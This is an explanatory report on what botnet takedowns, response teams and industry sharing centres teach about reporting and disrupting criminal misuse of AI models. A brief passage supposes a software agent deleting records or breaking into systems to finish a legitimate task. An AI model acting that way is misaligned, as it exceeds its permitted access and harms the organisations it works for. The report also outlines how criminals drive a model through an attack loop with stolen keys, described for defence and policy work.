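# What cybercrime takedowns and threat-sharing bodies teach about reporting and disrupting AI misuse

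## Botnets, AI misuse and the evidence each party holds

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model by a person or group to do harm, for example by breaking into computer networks, defrauding people, spying on dissidents or designing weapons. AI developers, the companies that train models and offer them to others, often hold the best evidence of misuse because many users reach a model through the developer's own servers. That evidence is rarely enough to stop a crime, because the victims and the criminal's other tools are outside the developer's systems and the developer can't arrest anyone.

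Online crime posed the same difficulty long before language models were sold as a service, and companies, technical volunteers, courts and police have built two kinds of arrangement to deal with it. A takedown is a coordinated action that cuts criminals off from infrastructure, accounts or tools. A threat-sharing body is a standing group whose members tell each other what they learn about attackers. Many takedowns have targeted botnets, which are networks of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely, so botnets are a good place to begin.

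### How a botnet works

Botnet operators take over ordinary computers and other devices, in most cases without the owner noticing. Qakbot's operators mostly sent spam email with a malicious attachment or link, according to the US Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. Gootloader's operators often tricked people into downloading the malware (malicious software), and spread it through compromised websites. NCSC Ireland, the country's cybersecurity centre, describes a botnet called BADBOX 2.0 whose operators compromised some devices before anyone bought them.

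A single infected machine is of little use to a botnet operator, who wants thousands to act together. Each machine therefore has to find a command server, the computer from which the operator sends instructions. The trade publication Dark Reading explains that criminals buy domain names and use the domain name system, the internet's directory, to translate each name into a server's address. The infected machine looks up the name, connects to that address and fetches its instructions. If a server goes down, the operator points the name at another one. If the malware carried the server's numeric address instead, the operator would lose the whole network as soon as a hosting company unplugged that server.

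A botnet's operator may order the infected computers to steal passwords, install more malware or flood a target with traffic until it drops offline. In March 2026 authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets built from more than three million routers, web cameras and similar devices. Krebs on Security (2026), citing the government's figures, reported that the operators of the oldest, Aisuru, had issued more than 200,000 attack commands. Other operators leave the attacks to someone else. Gootloader's operators used their botnet to infect more computers, then sold access to those computers to ransomware gangs, who lock a victim's files and demand payment. The Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) puts the losses of 44 American victims at about $28.8 million. The botnet's operator, the extortionist and the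 owner of the infected computer may not know one another.

Infected machines in this design look up a domain name to find their server, so whoever controls the name decides where they connect. A registrar, the company that administers a domain name, can change its records so that the name leads to a server run by defenders, called a sinkhole. *Am I Sending Traffic to a "Sinkhole"?* (Ullrich, 2013) notes that registrars sometimes do this voluntarily and sometimes under a court order. The criminal's server may still be running, but the infected machines no longer connect to it. Seizing the server instead stops the instructions and may yield the operator's records, but an operator who keeps the domain name can point it at a replacement. The American warrants of March 2026 covered both domains and servers.

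A sinkhole also produces a list of victims. The Shadowserver Foundation is a nonprofit that runs sinkholes and sends the results to network owners. Its *Sinkhole Events & Sinkhole HTTP Reports* (2022) lists what a typical record contains: the time, the network address and port, the network the address belongs to, the location, and the type of infection. In its worked example, a device in Blantyre, Malawi, with an Android infection called Hummer connected to the sinkhole at two minutes past midnight on 1 March 2022. The national response team, which receives reports of computer security incidents and coordinates the response, looks up who holds the address, usually an internet provider. Only the provider's customer records connect the address to a person.

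Diverting an infected machine's traffic does not remove the malware. In 2022 Shadowserver was still receiving connections from malware associated with Avalanche, a criminal platform taken down in 2016. The FBI went further against Qakbot by routing the botnet's traffic through its own servers and instructing infected machines to download an uninstaller. The operation identified more than 700,000 infected computers. It did not remove any other malware on them.

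Some botnets have no central server. In Sality, which dated from 2003, infected computers passed commands directly to one another, and each kept a list of well-connected "super peers" to communicate through. Seizing domains alone could not cut off that network. *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026) describes how the security firm CrowdStrike inserted false entries into those lists in August 2026, until more than 15,000 machines had lost contact with each other and with the operator. Police in four countries seized the domains that the machines could otherwise have used to fetch new malware.

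### A simple case of AI misuse

A criminal who wants an AI model to do most of the work of stealing a mid-sized retailer's customer records can pay for an account under a false name or steal an access key, the string of characters that a program sends with each request so that the AI developer knows which customer to bill. Customers leave these keys exposed in public code and mobile apps. Criminals also steal login sessions from infected computers, as ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access* (2026) describes. A stolen key can be resold, it charges the computing to someone else, and it makes the activity look like the rightful owner's, as Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) points out.

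The break-in then runs as a loop. Software on the criminal's machine sends the model a goal and some information about the retailer's website. The model returns a short program that scans the site for weaknesses. The software runs the program and sends back the output, and the model writes the next command based on the results. This repeats until the software gets into a database or the criminal gives up.

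Each turn of the loop passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can hold something close to a transcript of the attack, including the instructions, the attack code, the target's addresses and perhaps samples of the stolen data. It also has the network addresses the requests came from, the sign-up details and, if the criminal paid, the payment data. If the criminal used a stolen API key, the payment data lead to the key's owner instead.

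In a botnet case, the command server belongs to the criminal, and defenders need a registrar, a hosting company or a judge to take it away. The servers that run an AI model belong to its developer, which can ban an account or cancel a key the same afternoon without asking anyone. This gives developers an advantage over botnet hunters, but a ban has limited effect. The criminal loses access to one model and keeps the tools it has already written, along with any foothold inside the retailer's network. The criminal can continue with a new account, another stolen key, a rival developer's model or an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's servers. In that last case, no developer holds a transcript or has an account to close. Defenders could corrupt Sality's lists of peers, but they have no similar way to interfere with a model running on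 a criminal's own hardware.

### Who sees what

The evidence in both kinds of case lies scattered, and roughly in the same pattern.

| Party | In a botnet case | In an AI misuse case | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Little or nothing | Prompts, generated code, account and payment details, network addresses | What happened after the output left its servers; the person behind a stolen key |
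| Victim | Often nothing, sometimes a ransom note | Server logs, missing data; an odd bill if the key was theirs | Who did it, and whether a model was involved |
| Security firm | Malware samples and traffic from many customers | The same tools and addresses turning up at several victims | The prompts; subscribers' names |
| Internet provider | Which subscriber used an address, and when | The same | The purpose of the traffic |
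| Police | Complaints, seized servers, records obtained by warrant | The same | Most of the above, until somebody hands it over |

The developer seems to have the most detailed view, but that view ends abruptly. Anthropic wrote that its visibility into an influence operation, a campaign that covertly manipulates public debate, "ends once it's live", and it began one of its cases only after outside investigators sent a tip. A developer may also know little about its users, since people hide behind VPNs, foreign phone numbers and rotating accounts. A suspicious prompt may come from a thief or from a security tester with a contract, and the developer would have to check with the retailer whether it had agreed to the test.

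The retailer sees an intrusion from a rented server and has no particular reason to suspect that an AI model wrote the commands. A security firm may recognise the same attack tool at five companies without knowing who is using it. The internet provider knows its subscribers' names, but its traffic logs look much the same whether a subscriber is a criminal or an innocent person with an infected router.

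Police can compel disclosure, seize property and make arrests, which nobody else in the table can do, but they still depend on the others. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) describes an international operation against "booters", websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, in which academics and private firms worked alongside the police. Weekly checks tracked which sites still worked, and companies such as Cloudflare and Namecheap suspended the seized domains and redirected visitors to a police page. The Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes a similar division of labour. CrowdStrike did the engineering, the authorities seized the domains, and Shadowserver began working with internet providers and response teams to find the victims. Even so, nobody announced an arrest, and the operator remains unidentified.

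In AI, these parties share less with each other. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes attack patterns and lessons as "learned in isolation and shared inconsistently, if at all". *AI Integrity* (2026) suggests that governments could contribute profiles of hostile groups and attribute attacks to them, while companies could contribute incident reports, technical details of new methods and early signs of a coordinated campaign. That proposal concerns attacks on AI developers, but the evidence is divided in the same way when a criminal uses a developer's model against someone else.

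### Sharing, reporting and responding

People use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" almost interchangeably, but rules written for one can damage another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, usefully separates the three in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

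The Forum defines information sharing as a continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It is typically voluntary, and its purpose is learning and prevention. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to a designated authority that a qualifying event has occurred. The law usually requires it, often within a deadline, and its purpose is oversight. Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it while it is still going on.

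In the retailer's case, the developer would be sharing information if it sent rival developers the indicators it had found, meaning technical traces such as server addresses or file fingerprints. It would be reporting if it filed a notice with a regulator. It would be responding if it banned the account, cancelled the stolen key or warned the retailer. A developer could do one of these and neglect the others, for example by reporting to the regulator on time but leaving the criminal able to keep copying the database.

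The Forum concludes from this that companies will say less in a sharing group if taking part can trigger a legal duty to report. It also warns that reports will be premature and unreliable if deadlines are set as though companies already know the root cause, and that a duty to report does not give anyone the staff to act on reports. The Forum's members are among the companies that reporting laws would bind, so its preference for narrow definitions and generous deadlines deserves some suspicion, but its point about staffing holds regardless of that interest.

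The scheme fits crime imperfectly. The Forum describes response as mainly the job of the affected developer's own teams, which suits a breach at the developer better than a crime against someone else, such as a burglary at a retailer. A takedown also counts as response, but a coalition of outsiders carries it out, largely by acting on other people's property. A referral, in which a developer tells the police about a user without being asked, does not fit neatly into any category. Like a report, it goes one way to an authority, but often no law requires it and no regulator has defined the threshold for making one.

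Misuse should also be kept separate from harm that a model causes without any criminal involved. The Forum's brief lists misuse next to "loss of control", and the AI incident laws of 2025 and 2026 often call both "incidents". A software agent doing a legitimate task can delete a company's records or break into a system because that is the quickest way to finish. Banning the user doesn't fix this; the developer has to change the model or the limits placed on it. The developer may also prefer to stay silent, since the evidence implicates its own model, and this strengthens the case for compulsory reporting. In misuse cases the evidence implicates an outsider, who will move as soon as word gets out, so speed and discretion matter.

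A criminal who sets a broad aim and lets the model choose the steps is still misusing it, because the harmful purpose came from the criminal. Such cases can be harder to classify, but in those Anthropic described, people still chose the targets and decided how to profit, even where the model did nearly everything in between.

### Four questions for any arrangement

Botnet takedowns, sharing groups and the newer schemes for AI differ in almost every detail, but each has to answer the same four questions.

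1. Who may lawfully act? A company that takes over a criminal's domain starts to receive whatever the infected machines send, including stolen personal data, and may gain the power to command them. Dark Reading reported doubts about whether security firms may do this at all. For Gootloader the American authorities went to court first. An AI developer has the opposite problem: it can shut out its own user freely, but passing that user's conversations to a rival or to the police raises questions of privacy law.

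2. Why do the parties trust each other? Shared evidence can leak, warn the suspect or come back to hurt the company that supplied it. The Forum says that sharing loses its value quickly once participants fear penalties, lawsuits or commercial harm. Recipients take a risk too, since acting on a mistaken indicator can cut off an innocent customer.

3. How do competitors come to cooperate? One developer's ban may simply deliver the criminal to the next developer, so rivals gain from warning each other, yet each warning also admits a weakness. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which surveyed how AI developers handle reports of flaws in their models, found little evidence that they pass them to competitors, even where the same flaw could plausibly affect both. A flaw report differs from evidence about a criminal, but the reluctance probably carries over.

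4. How fast does it work? Sality ran for 23 years before anyone broke it up. Anthropic has described intrusions that took two or three hours, and an espionage group whose software rebuilt its malware automatically whenever a security product caught it. Against that group, a file fingerprint that spends a week with the lawyers is useless on arrival. Knowledge of how the group works, or who its members are, would keep longer.

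## 1988–2008: emergency response teams and industry sharing centres

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself between computers on the internet. Within a day it had infected about 6,000 of the 60,000 machines then online, according to Purdue cyberTAP's *Do you know what the Morris worm is?* (2024). Morris seems to have intended a harmless experiment, but the program left infected machines with no capacity for other work.

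University researchers stopped the worm in about two days, mostly by phoning and emailing people they already knew. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020), a history that draws on interviews with 17 early responders, reports that this was awkward because people couldn't be sure that an emailed fix wasn't another virus, or that a caller claiming to be from MIT really was.

DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that sponsored the internet, wanted something more dependable. William Scherlis, a DARPA official, wrote a memo proposing a "National Computer Infection Action Team", as Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015) recounts. Twelve days after the worm, DARPA's deputy director for research ran into the head of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and the two agreed to start a team in Pittsburgh. DARPA announced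 the Computer Emergency Response Team, later the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), on 6 December, and the team received its first call that night.

### A number to call

CERT/CC began with a handshake agreement and had four part-time staff by the end of its first week. Its main job was to be "a reliable, trusted, 24 hour, single point of contact for computer emergencies". Some of the people answering the phone, including the director's administrative assistant, had no background in security. They wrote down the details and passed them to someone who did. The assistant later became a leader in helping other countries start response teams. A handbook CERT/CC published in 1998 ranked the willingness to follow procedures and deal professionally with callers well above technical experience.

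Around 1991, two hackers in Denmark tried to get into NASA's computers. NASA told CERT/CC and the Danish computing centre that ran the network the hackers were using. The centre worked with CERT/CC and the Danish police to identify and catch them. NASA couldn't search a Danish network, and the Danes might never have noticed the attempts, so the case depended on each side knowing which contact point to call. The Danish research network then formed its own response team.

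CERT/CC could not order anyone to disconnect a computer or hand over a log, or fine those who refused. Network operators cooperated because they expected to need help themselves, and sometimes because they had money at stake. In 1992 hackers attacked American and European government sites from computers at three Australian universities. NASA subsidised Australia's internet connection, so the universities risked losing research funding if they failed to stop the attacks. They stopped the attacks and asked their government to fund a permanent response team. When it refused, they set one up anyway. Voluntary cooperation worked well in this case, but a hosting company that earns money from criminals lacks the universities' financial incentive to help.

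### Joining FIRST

One contact point could not serve every network. In October 1989 a second worm, WANK (Worms Against Nuclear Killers), spread through a different kind of network. Teams at several sites analysed it separately, and their small errors hid the fact that they were all studying the same program. Teams also had trouble with languages, time zones and differing conventions, according to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). FIRST began in 1990, when eleven teams formed a joint system to coordinate their work, and it took its name two years later. Nine of the eleven teams belonged to US government agencies.

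FIRST's founders largely knew each other, and they needed a way to admit people they didn't know. An existing member had to nominate each candidate, and two-thirds of the steering committee had to approve it. The candidate gave its contact details and policies, and said whom it served and how it could communicate securely. By 1998 it also had to supply an encryption key so other members could send it confidential messages and check that its replies were genuine. The process later became stricter. HostingAdvice's *FIRST Empowers Incident Response Teams to Fight Emerging Security Threats* mentions two sponsors, at least one of which must visit the candidate's premises.

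FIRST worried about competition early on. By September 1996 companies made up 39 percent of its members, and a task force warned that commercial teams might withhold information because of rivalry or confidentiality agreements with paying customers. Slayton and Clarke found that this worry faded, partly because many early leaders moved from universities and government to private firms and kept their friendships. Their evidence comes mostly from people who built the system, so it probably makes the system look slightly better than it was. Still, companies kept joining, and by January 2026 FIRST had more than 820 teams in over 110 countries, according to SecurityBrief's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026).

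European teams wanted a more careful check than FIRST's. They had already tried a central coordinator, EuroCERT, which closed in 1999 after some teams complained that it was too "top-down" and competed with their own work. In 2000 they launched Trusted Introducer, a service that lists any legitimate team and, for a fee, checks whether a team follows agreed practices before accrediting it. By the end of 2001 it had listed 55 teams and accredited eight. Five years later it had listed 92 and accredited 48.

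Accreditation gives no one the power to punish a bad member except by removing it. Under TF-CSIRT's *Dispute Resolution Procedure*, which covers the European teams, a team with a complaint about another should first raise it with that team.

### How far a report may travel

Members also need to know what they may do with a report they receive, so senders label documents using the Traffic Light Protocol. The protocol began in Britain, and *ISTLP* (Stikvoort, 2009) adapted it for Europe's accredited teams, using a version from the British government's infrastructure security centre. The current standard (FIRST, 2022) has four labels: RED, AMBER, GREEN and CLEAR.

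Suppose a criminal steals a retailer's customer records with the help of an AI model. The retailer's response team writes a one-page report that names the retailer, explains the flaw in its shop software and gives the address of the server that received the stolen data.

If the team marks the report RED and presents it at a meeting of six retailers, the people in the room must not share its contents with anyone else, even their own colleagues. This protects the victim well, but the person who could block the criminal's server is probably not at the meeting and so cannot be told.

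AMBER lets each recipient pass the report to colleagues and clients who need it to protect themselves. A security firm could use the server's address to protect its customers. For a national response team, "clients" means everyone the team serves, which may include every network operator in the country. If the retailer wants the report to stay inside each recipient's organisation, it has to write AMBER+STRICT, because AMBER alone could add thousands of readers.

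Under GREEN, recipients may share the report with peers and partner organisations in their community, but may not post it on a public website. If the sender doesn't specify a community, the default is the whole cybersecurity and defence community. The retailer would be wise to remove its name first. CLEAR puts no limit on sharing, so the retailer would probably cut the report down to the software flaw and the server's address, because the criminal can read it too.

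In practice a team may write two or three versions of the same report. A recipient who wants to share more widely than the label permits must ask the sender, and the sender can add further restrictions. The protocol is not legally binding, but the White House's *Federal Government Use of TLP* (2024) commits US agencies to following it because partners need to trust how the government handles their data. The standard does not override freedom of information laws, so a public body might have to release a RED document. If privacy law forbids an AI developer to share a user's conversations, marking them RED would not make sharing them lawful.

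When the Melissa virus spread in March 1999, FIRST needed almost four days to collect reports from its members and compile a global summary. To speed up this kind of work, European teams then worked on IODEF, a standard format that would let one team's computers read another's incident reports. Contributors kept adding options until Stikvoort, who had helped found the Dutch academic team, joked, "I could define my mother-in-law using IODEF." Teams could use the format only after agreeing separately on how to fill in the fields, and most exchanges stayed slow and personal.

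### Sharing centres for whole industries

Response teams mostly looked after particular networks. By the late 1990s the US government was also worried about attacks on banks, power grids and telephone systems, most of which belonged to private companies. In May 1998 President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63 (PDD-63), which encouraged industry to create a single information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for the whole private sector. The directive left the design to companies but suggested a technical body with no regulatory or police role. Companies preferred to talk to others with the same systems and attackers, so industries formed their own centres.

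The financial sector opened its centre, FS-ISAC, in October 1999. Banks have good reasons to keep quiet about a break-in, because customers may leave, regulators may ask questions and rivals may use it in a sales pitch. FS-ISAC therefore let members report under their own name or anonymously. The system confirmed that an anonymous sender was a member and gave the other members the technical details without the bank's name. Anonymity made it easier to admit a problem but harder to ask follow-up questions. It also gave limited protection when the details of an attack pointed to an obvious victim.

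Member banks paid for the service, and larger institutions generally paid more. This funding kept the centre free of government control but left out thousands of small banks and credit unions. In 2003 the Treasury spent about $2 million to help extend the service to them.

In its early years FS-ISAC sent reports to its members but not to the government. This restriction made banks willing to share information, but it also kept the information from others who needed it. In February 2000, attackers knocked Yahoo, eBay and other large websites offline by flooding them with traffic. The Associated Press reported that banks had received warnings through FS-ISAC days earlier, and that the centre's rules barred them from passing the warnings to the FBI. Most of the companies under attack were outside the financial industry, so the warnings did not help them.

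Other sectors had similar trouble. In 2001 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, looked at four ISACs and found that only the electricity industry's had a working two-way exchange with the FBI's infrastructure protection centre. The government wanted reports from companies, which complained that they got little back.

Public funding has a different weakness, because it can be withdrawn. MS-ISAC, the centre for American state and local governments, relied on federal funding until the Department of Homeland Security ended its agreement in September 2025, and it then turned to membership fees. The AI-ISAC that the US government proposed in 2025 will face the same choice between insecure public funding and fees that keep small organisations out.

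It is hard to say how much crime the ISACs prevented, because their reports are confidential and a bank that blocks a server after a warning rarely learns whether the criminals would have attacked the bank. Banks kept paying for membership, which is some evidence that they found the service useful, though membership also looks good to regulators.

### Analysts and agents in one office

The National Cyber-Forensics and Training Alliance (NCFTA) is a nonprofit in Pittsburgh that brings companies and police together. It grew out of work that the FBI supported there in the late 1990s. Companies pay dues and can send analysts to work in its offices alongside an FBI unit.

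When a bank's analyst notices a new kind of fraud, they can ask a colleague from another company whether it has seen the fraud too. If it has, an agent nearby can check whether the pattern matches an open case and, if the evidence is good enough, seek a warrant. This can take an afternoon, while a formal request between companies might take weeks. Each company still chooses what to share, and agreements limit how the others may use it. But people who share an office know who works for which company, so companies get confidentiality but not the anonymity that FS-ISAC could offer.

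The best-known case from this period is DarkMarket, an online forum where criminals traded stolen card details. The FBI agent Keith Mularski, who worked from the NCFTA's offices, joined the forum under the name Master Splyntr and ended up running its server. In October 2008, the FBI announced 56 arrests and estimated that the operation had prevented $70 million in losses, a figure that is difficult to check. FIRST and FS-ISAC could not have produced those arrests by themselves.

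Working this closely with government agents carries a legal risk. A company can usually inspect its own systems as it likes, but if an agent asks it to look for something, an American court may treat the search as a government search that needed a warrant.

### Distance from police and regulators

Most response teams kept further from the police than the NCFTA did. A victim who calls for technical help may not want a criminal investigation, and a foreign team may not want its information to reach another country's spies. FIRST launched an initiative at its 2008 conference to ease tensions between police and security experts, according to its *Press Releases*, and announced an alliance with international police a year later.

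By then many governments were setting up national response teams, and some put them inside police or intelligence agencies. Morgus, Skierka and colleagues (2015), in *National CSIRTs and Their Role in Computer Security Incident Response*, argue that this damages the trust the teams depend on. They recommend that a national team should not belong or report directly to a police or intelligence agency, censor content, or help with offensive hacking. They mostly interviewed people in the United States and Europe, so their account fits democracies best.

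In November 2015, reports suggested that CERT/CC had helped the FBI identify users of Tor, a system for browsing the web anonymously. Morgus and colleagues note speculation that CERT/CC would lose its reputation as an honest broker. In February 2016, a federal judge confirmed that researchers at the Software Engineering Institute, CERT/CC's parent, had found a suspect's network address during work funded by the Defense Department. The government had then obtained the address with a subpoena. Formal independence from the police would not have prevented this. A team that wants to keep information from investigators has to avoid collecting it or delete it before a subpoena arrives.

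Response teams' independence from regulators is under more pressure than before. The EU, for example, now sets deadlines for companies to report serious incidents, and national response teams often receive the reports. *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (Dominioni and Hinkel, 2025) recommends giving national teams stronger legal authority to request information, because a team that relies on goodwill may receive none. It also finds that teams lose trust when they are too close to the defence sector. A team can probably have some legal powers and still be trusted, but victims will want to know whether asking for help could lead to a fine.

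### What trust can bear

Slayton and Clarke's main finding is that rules and accreditation only partly replaced personal trust. An encryption key can prove that a message came from the Dutch team, but not that the team will keep a secret. Stikvoort, who helped run Trusted Introducer, called it a "boundary condition for trust" and thought that people still had to build trust themselves. The organisers of a European training course for new responders added a social event on the Friday night because participants wanted time to get to know each other. Building trust in person favours people who can meet often, and African teams did not join FIRST until 2010.

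Supporters of response teams also claim that technical experts can keep working together when their governments don't. Tanczer, Brass and Carr interviewed response team staff for *CSIRTs and Global Cybersecurity* (2018) and concluded that shared knowledge and norms let them cooperate despite tensions that block diplomats. In 2004, for example, Chinese, Japanese and Korean response teams held a joint exercise while Chinese and Korean hackers were attacking Japanese sites over wartime grievances. A year later, their governments agreed that the teams should cooperate.

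FIRST's record since then is less encouraging. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, on a list that restricted American business with it, and that September FIRST suspended the company. As an American corporation, FIRST had to follow American law whatever its members preferred. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2019), it was unclear whether the information members exchange might count as a restricted technology export. FierceTelecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei* reported that Huawei lost access to FIRST's specialist discussion groups and to an automated platform for sharing malware information. FIRST did not accuse Huawei's team of leaking anything, and said that it regretted the decision and wanted to limit the effect of sanctions on responders.

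The government later made an exception for some technical cooperation with Huawei. *U.S. Commerce Department Clarifies Rules for Dealing with Huawei in Standards Setting* (2020) describes a rule that let companies release certain technology without a licence while developing international standards. Writing a standard together is very different from exchanging details of a live attack, so a sharing body that wants similar protection would be wise to get it in writing before a dispute begins.

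In March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members. CovertAction Magazine, a partisan outlet hostile to US policy, lists the Russian central bank's team, the national team RU-CERT and several commercial security firms among them. If the list is right, FIRST suspended teams for their nationality, not their conduct. The security company Kaspersky objected, in Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Kaspersky's statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (2022), that the decision called into question "the fundamental principle of trust". Other members may have disagreed, because even an honest Russian company can be made to obey a government that is at war with another member's country.

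Tanczer, Brass and Carr conducted their interviews before the suspensions, so the suspensions don't refute their findings. Technical cooperation can survive considerable hostility between governments, as it did in East Asia, but it is much less likely to survive sanctions and open war. In 2023, Serge Droz of FIRST was still comparing responders to firefighters who work together whatever the politics, according to Digital Watch's *CSIRTs*. Some Russian and Western responders may well still call each other despite the suspensions. But Dominioni and Hinkel, who spoke to both FIRST and the Russian national team in 2025, found that distrust was worse between countries than within them, and that some teams answer a foreign request only once the attack has started to reach their own networks.

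## 2008–2010: the volunteer coalition against the Conficker worm

Response teams and sharing centres mostly passed on warnings and left each recipient to protect its own network. Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, required joint action. To cut its author off from the infected machines, defenders had to block hundreds of domain names a day, and later tens of thousands, and no single company or government controlled them all. In early 2009, volunteers from software firms, universities and the businesses that run the domain name system formed what became known as the Conficker Working Group to do this.

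The fullest account of their work is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), which the US Department of Homeland Security funded. The Rendon Group, a consultancy, interviewed 15 members of the working group. According to Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of the working group's papers, two of them had helped secure the funding. Members also reviewed the draft and helped write the recommendations. The verdict is therefore largely the working group's own, although more than one interviewee told the consultants not to gloss over the failures.

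### 250 names a day

Conficker exploited a flaw that Microsoft had fixed a month before the worm appeared, but in January 2009 about 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the fix. A second version (B), released in late December 2008, also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords. The British, French and German armed forces found the worm on their computers. In *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009) estimated that there were under one million active infections of the first version (A) and under three million of B, and thought the larger numbers in the press were probably too high.

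Most botnet operators of the time used a few dozen fixed domains, which defenders had become good at blocking. Conficker's author instead used a formula to generate domain names from the date. Each infected machine got the date from a website such as Google or Yahoo and used the formula to produce 250 random-looking names with endings such as .com or .info. It then tried all 250 several times a day. The author could run the same formula in advance, register one of the names and wait for the machines to connect.

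Researchers soon extracted the formula from the worm's code, so they could calculate the domain names for any future date and register them before the worm's operators could. This method depends on knowing where the criminal will go next, and an AI developer that bans an account has no formula for predicting which account the same person will use next.

Registering a domain name didn't give defenders control of the infected machines. The author had built a public key into the worm, and infected machines rejected any file that lacked a matching digital signature, which only the author could produce. The volunteers could count the machines that contacted their sinkholes, but they could not send out an uninstaller like the one the FBI later used against Qakbot.

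The security firm FireEye had tried this approach a few months earlier, in November 2008, when it registered the domain names that a spam botnet called Srizbi was due to use. After about two weeks FireEye ran short of money and stopped, and Srizbi's operators regained control of the infected computers.

The same thing nearly happened with Conficker. Versions A and B produced different lists of domain names, so defenders had to cover 500 names a day. The firm Support Intelligence was registering them at its own expense, with some contributions from other companies. CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and the Industry Response*, an excerpt from a Microsoft security report, puts the cost of buying that many at thousands of dollars a day. On 28 January 2009, Support Intelligence asked for help from ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the domain name system.

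The group turned to the registries, which run every name under a particular ending, or top-level domain, and can withhold a name from sale without buying it. On 3 February, security researchers, the FBI, ICANN and three large registry companies met in Atlanta, where they were already attending a conference on the domain name system. According to ICANN's chronology, *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), the meeting led to a routine in which researchers calculated each day's names and sent them to the registries, which blocked them. The three companies ran all five endings that version A used. Version B added three more, including China's .cn. The group had worried about getting China's cooperation, but the Chinese authorities agreed quickly once a public holiday was over.

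Microsoft announced the coalition on 12 February and offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest and conviction of the worm's author. By then the group had secured every domain name Conficker would generate over the next ten days.

### 50,000 names a day

Four days later the author released a modified version B that could receive updates without contacting a domain. A much larger rewrite, version C, followed within weeks. From 1 April, machines running C would choose from 50,000 new domain names a day under about 110 endings, most of them country codes.

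| | Versions A and B | Version C |
|---|---|---|
| Names generated each day | 250 per version | 50,000 |
| Top-level domains | 5 for A, 8 for B | About 110 |
| Names each machine tried | All 250 | 500, chosen at random |
| Machines that one missed name could reach in a day | All those running that version | About 1 percent |

The last row follows from the two above it. Machines running version A or B all tried the same list, so the defenders had to block all 250 names because the author needed only one free name. Blocking 249 of them, or 99.6 percent, would have protected nobody. With version C, the chance that a given machine would try a given name was 500 in 50,000, or 1 percent.

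The worm's author could still reach many machines by registering one name a day. Symantec's *W32.Downadup.C Pseudo-Random Domain Name Generation* (2009) estimated that this would reach about a third of them within a month. That estimate is a little high if each machine picks new names at random every day, because some machines will contact the author's domains more than once. The share reached after 30 days is then 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent.

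The defenders had little room for error. If they blocked 99.9 percent of the 50,000 names, they would miss 50. By the same formula, if the worm's author found and registered all 50, he could reach 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ of the machines in a day, or about 40 percent. Version C made a single mistake much less serious but made mistakes more likely, and it forced the group to recruit about a hundred more registries in under a month.

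Version C also let infected machines pass updates directly to one another, so the 1 percent that reached the author could update the rest. Some members thought the 50,000 names were a decoy to exhaust the defenders while the author sent updates this way.

### The missed names

The group made its worst mistakes before version C's long lists were in use. On 10 and 17 March, members failed to register domain names that the earlier versions were due to try, and machines that reached them downloaded version C. The Rendon Group counts two missed names in its chronology but three elsewhere. CAIDA, an internet measurement group in California, independently recorded the effect. By 18 March it was seeing 14 million packets an hour of the kind version C machines used to find each other.

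Some machines had moved to version C on 5 March, so those mistakes did not cause all the upgrades. In all, nearly a million machines moved to version C. On 19 March one member wrote to the others, "We've lost the battle from a/b to c", though most of the infected machines were still running the older versions and remained cut off.

The Rendon Group blames human error, including mistakes in generating the lists. Many members had full-time jobs and volunteered at night and on weekends, so nobody had much time to double-check the lists. The report recommends hiring two or three people to keep track of daily tasks while volunteers do the expert work. Some interviewees doubted that paid staff would have caught every error. The group later calculated names months ahead and used software to check that each had been blocked before its date, which probably helped more than paid staff would have.

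Newspapers and television predicted disaster for 1 April. The registries blocked that day's domain names and nothing happened. About a week later, the worm's author sent version C machines another program through their direct connections to each other, which domain blocking could not have cut off. The program installed spam software and a fake antivirus product that prompted victims to pay.

### Contracts, consent and court orders

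The working group had no legal powers. It didn't need any for .com or .info, because the registries already controlled the names under those endings and ICANN could waive the fees and contract terms that would have got in their way.

National registries were harder to bring in. ICANN had never tried to contact all of them in an emergency, and some of its contact details were wrong or led to people without authority to act. One registry accused ICANN of threatening it. Some said domestic rules barred them from blocking the names, and others wanted a court order first. Piscitello points out that when the list changes daily, even one day spent on a court order can delay the response. This would matter less if a judge approved months of names at once, which is possible when anyone with the formula can calculate them in advance. But in 2009 there was no established way to request such an order,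 and companies only began asking courts for this kind of authority in 2010.

According to Microsoft, all 110 registries were cooperating by 1 April. The Rendon Group says the vast majority cooperated but a few felt unable to, which is more believable given the objections it describes. Some registries later stopped blocking version C's domain names because of the cost and legal doubts.

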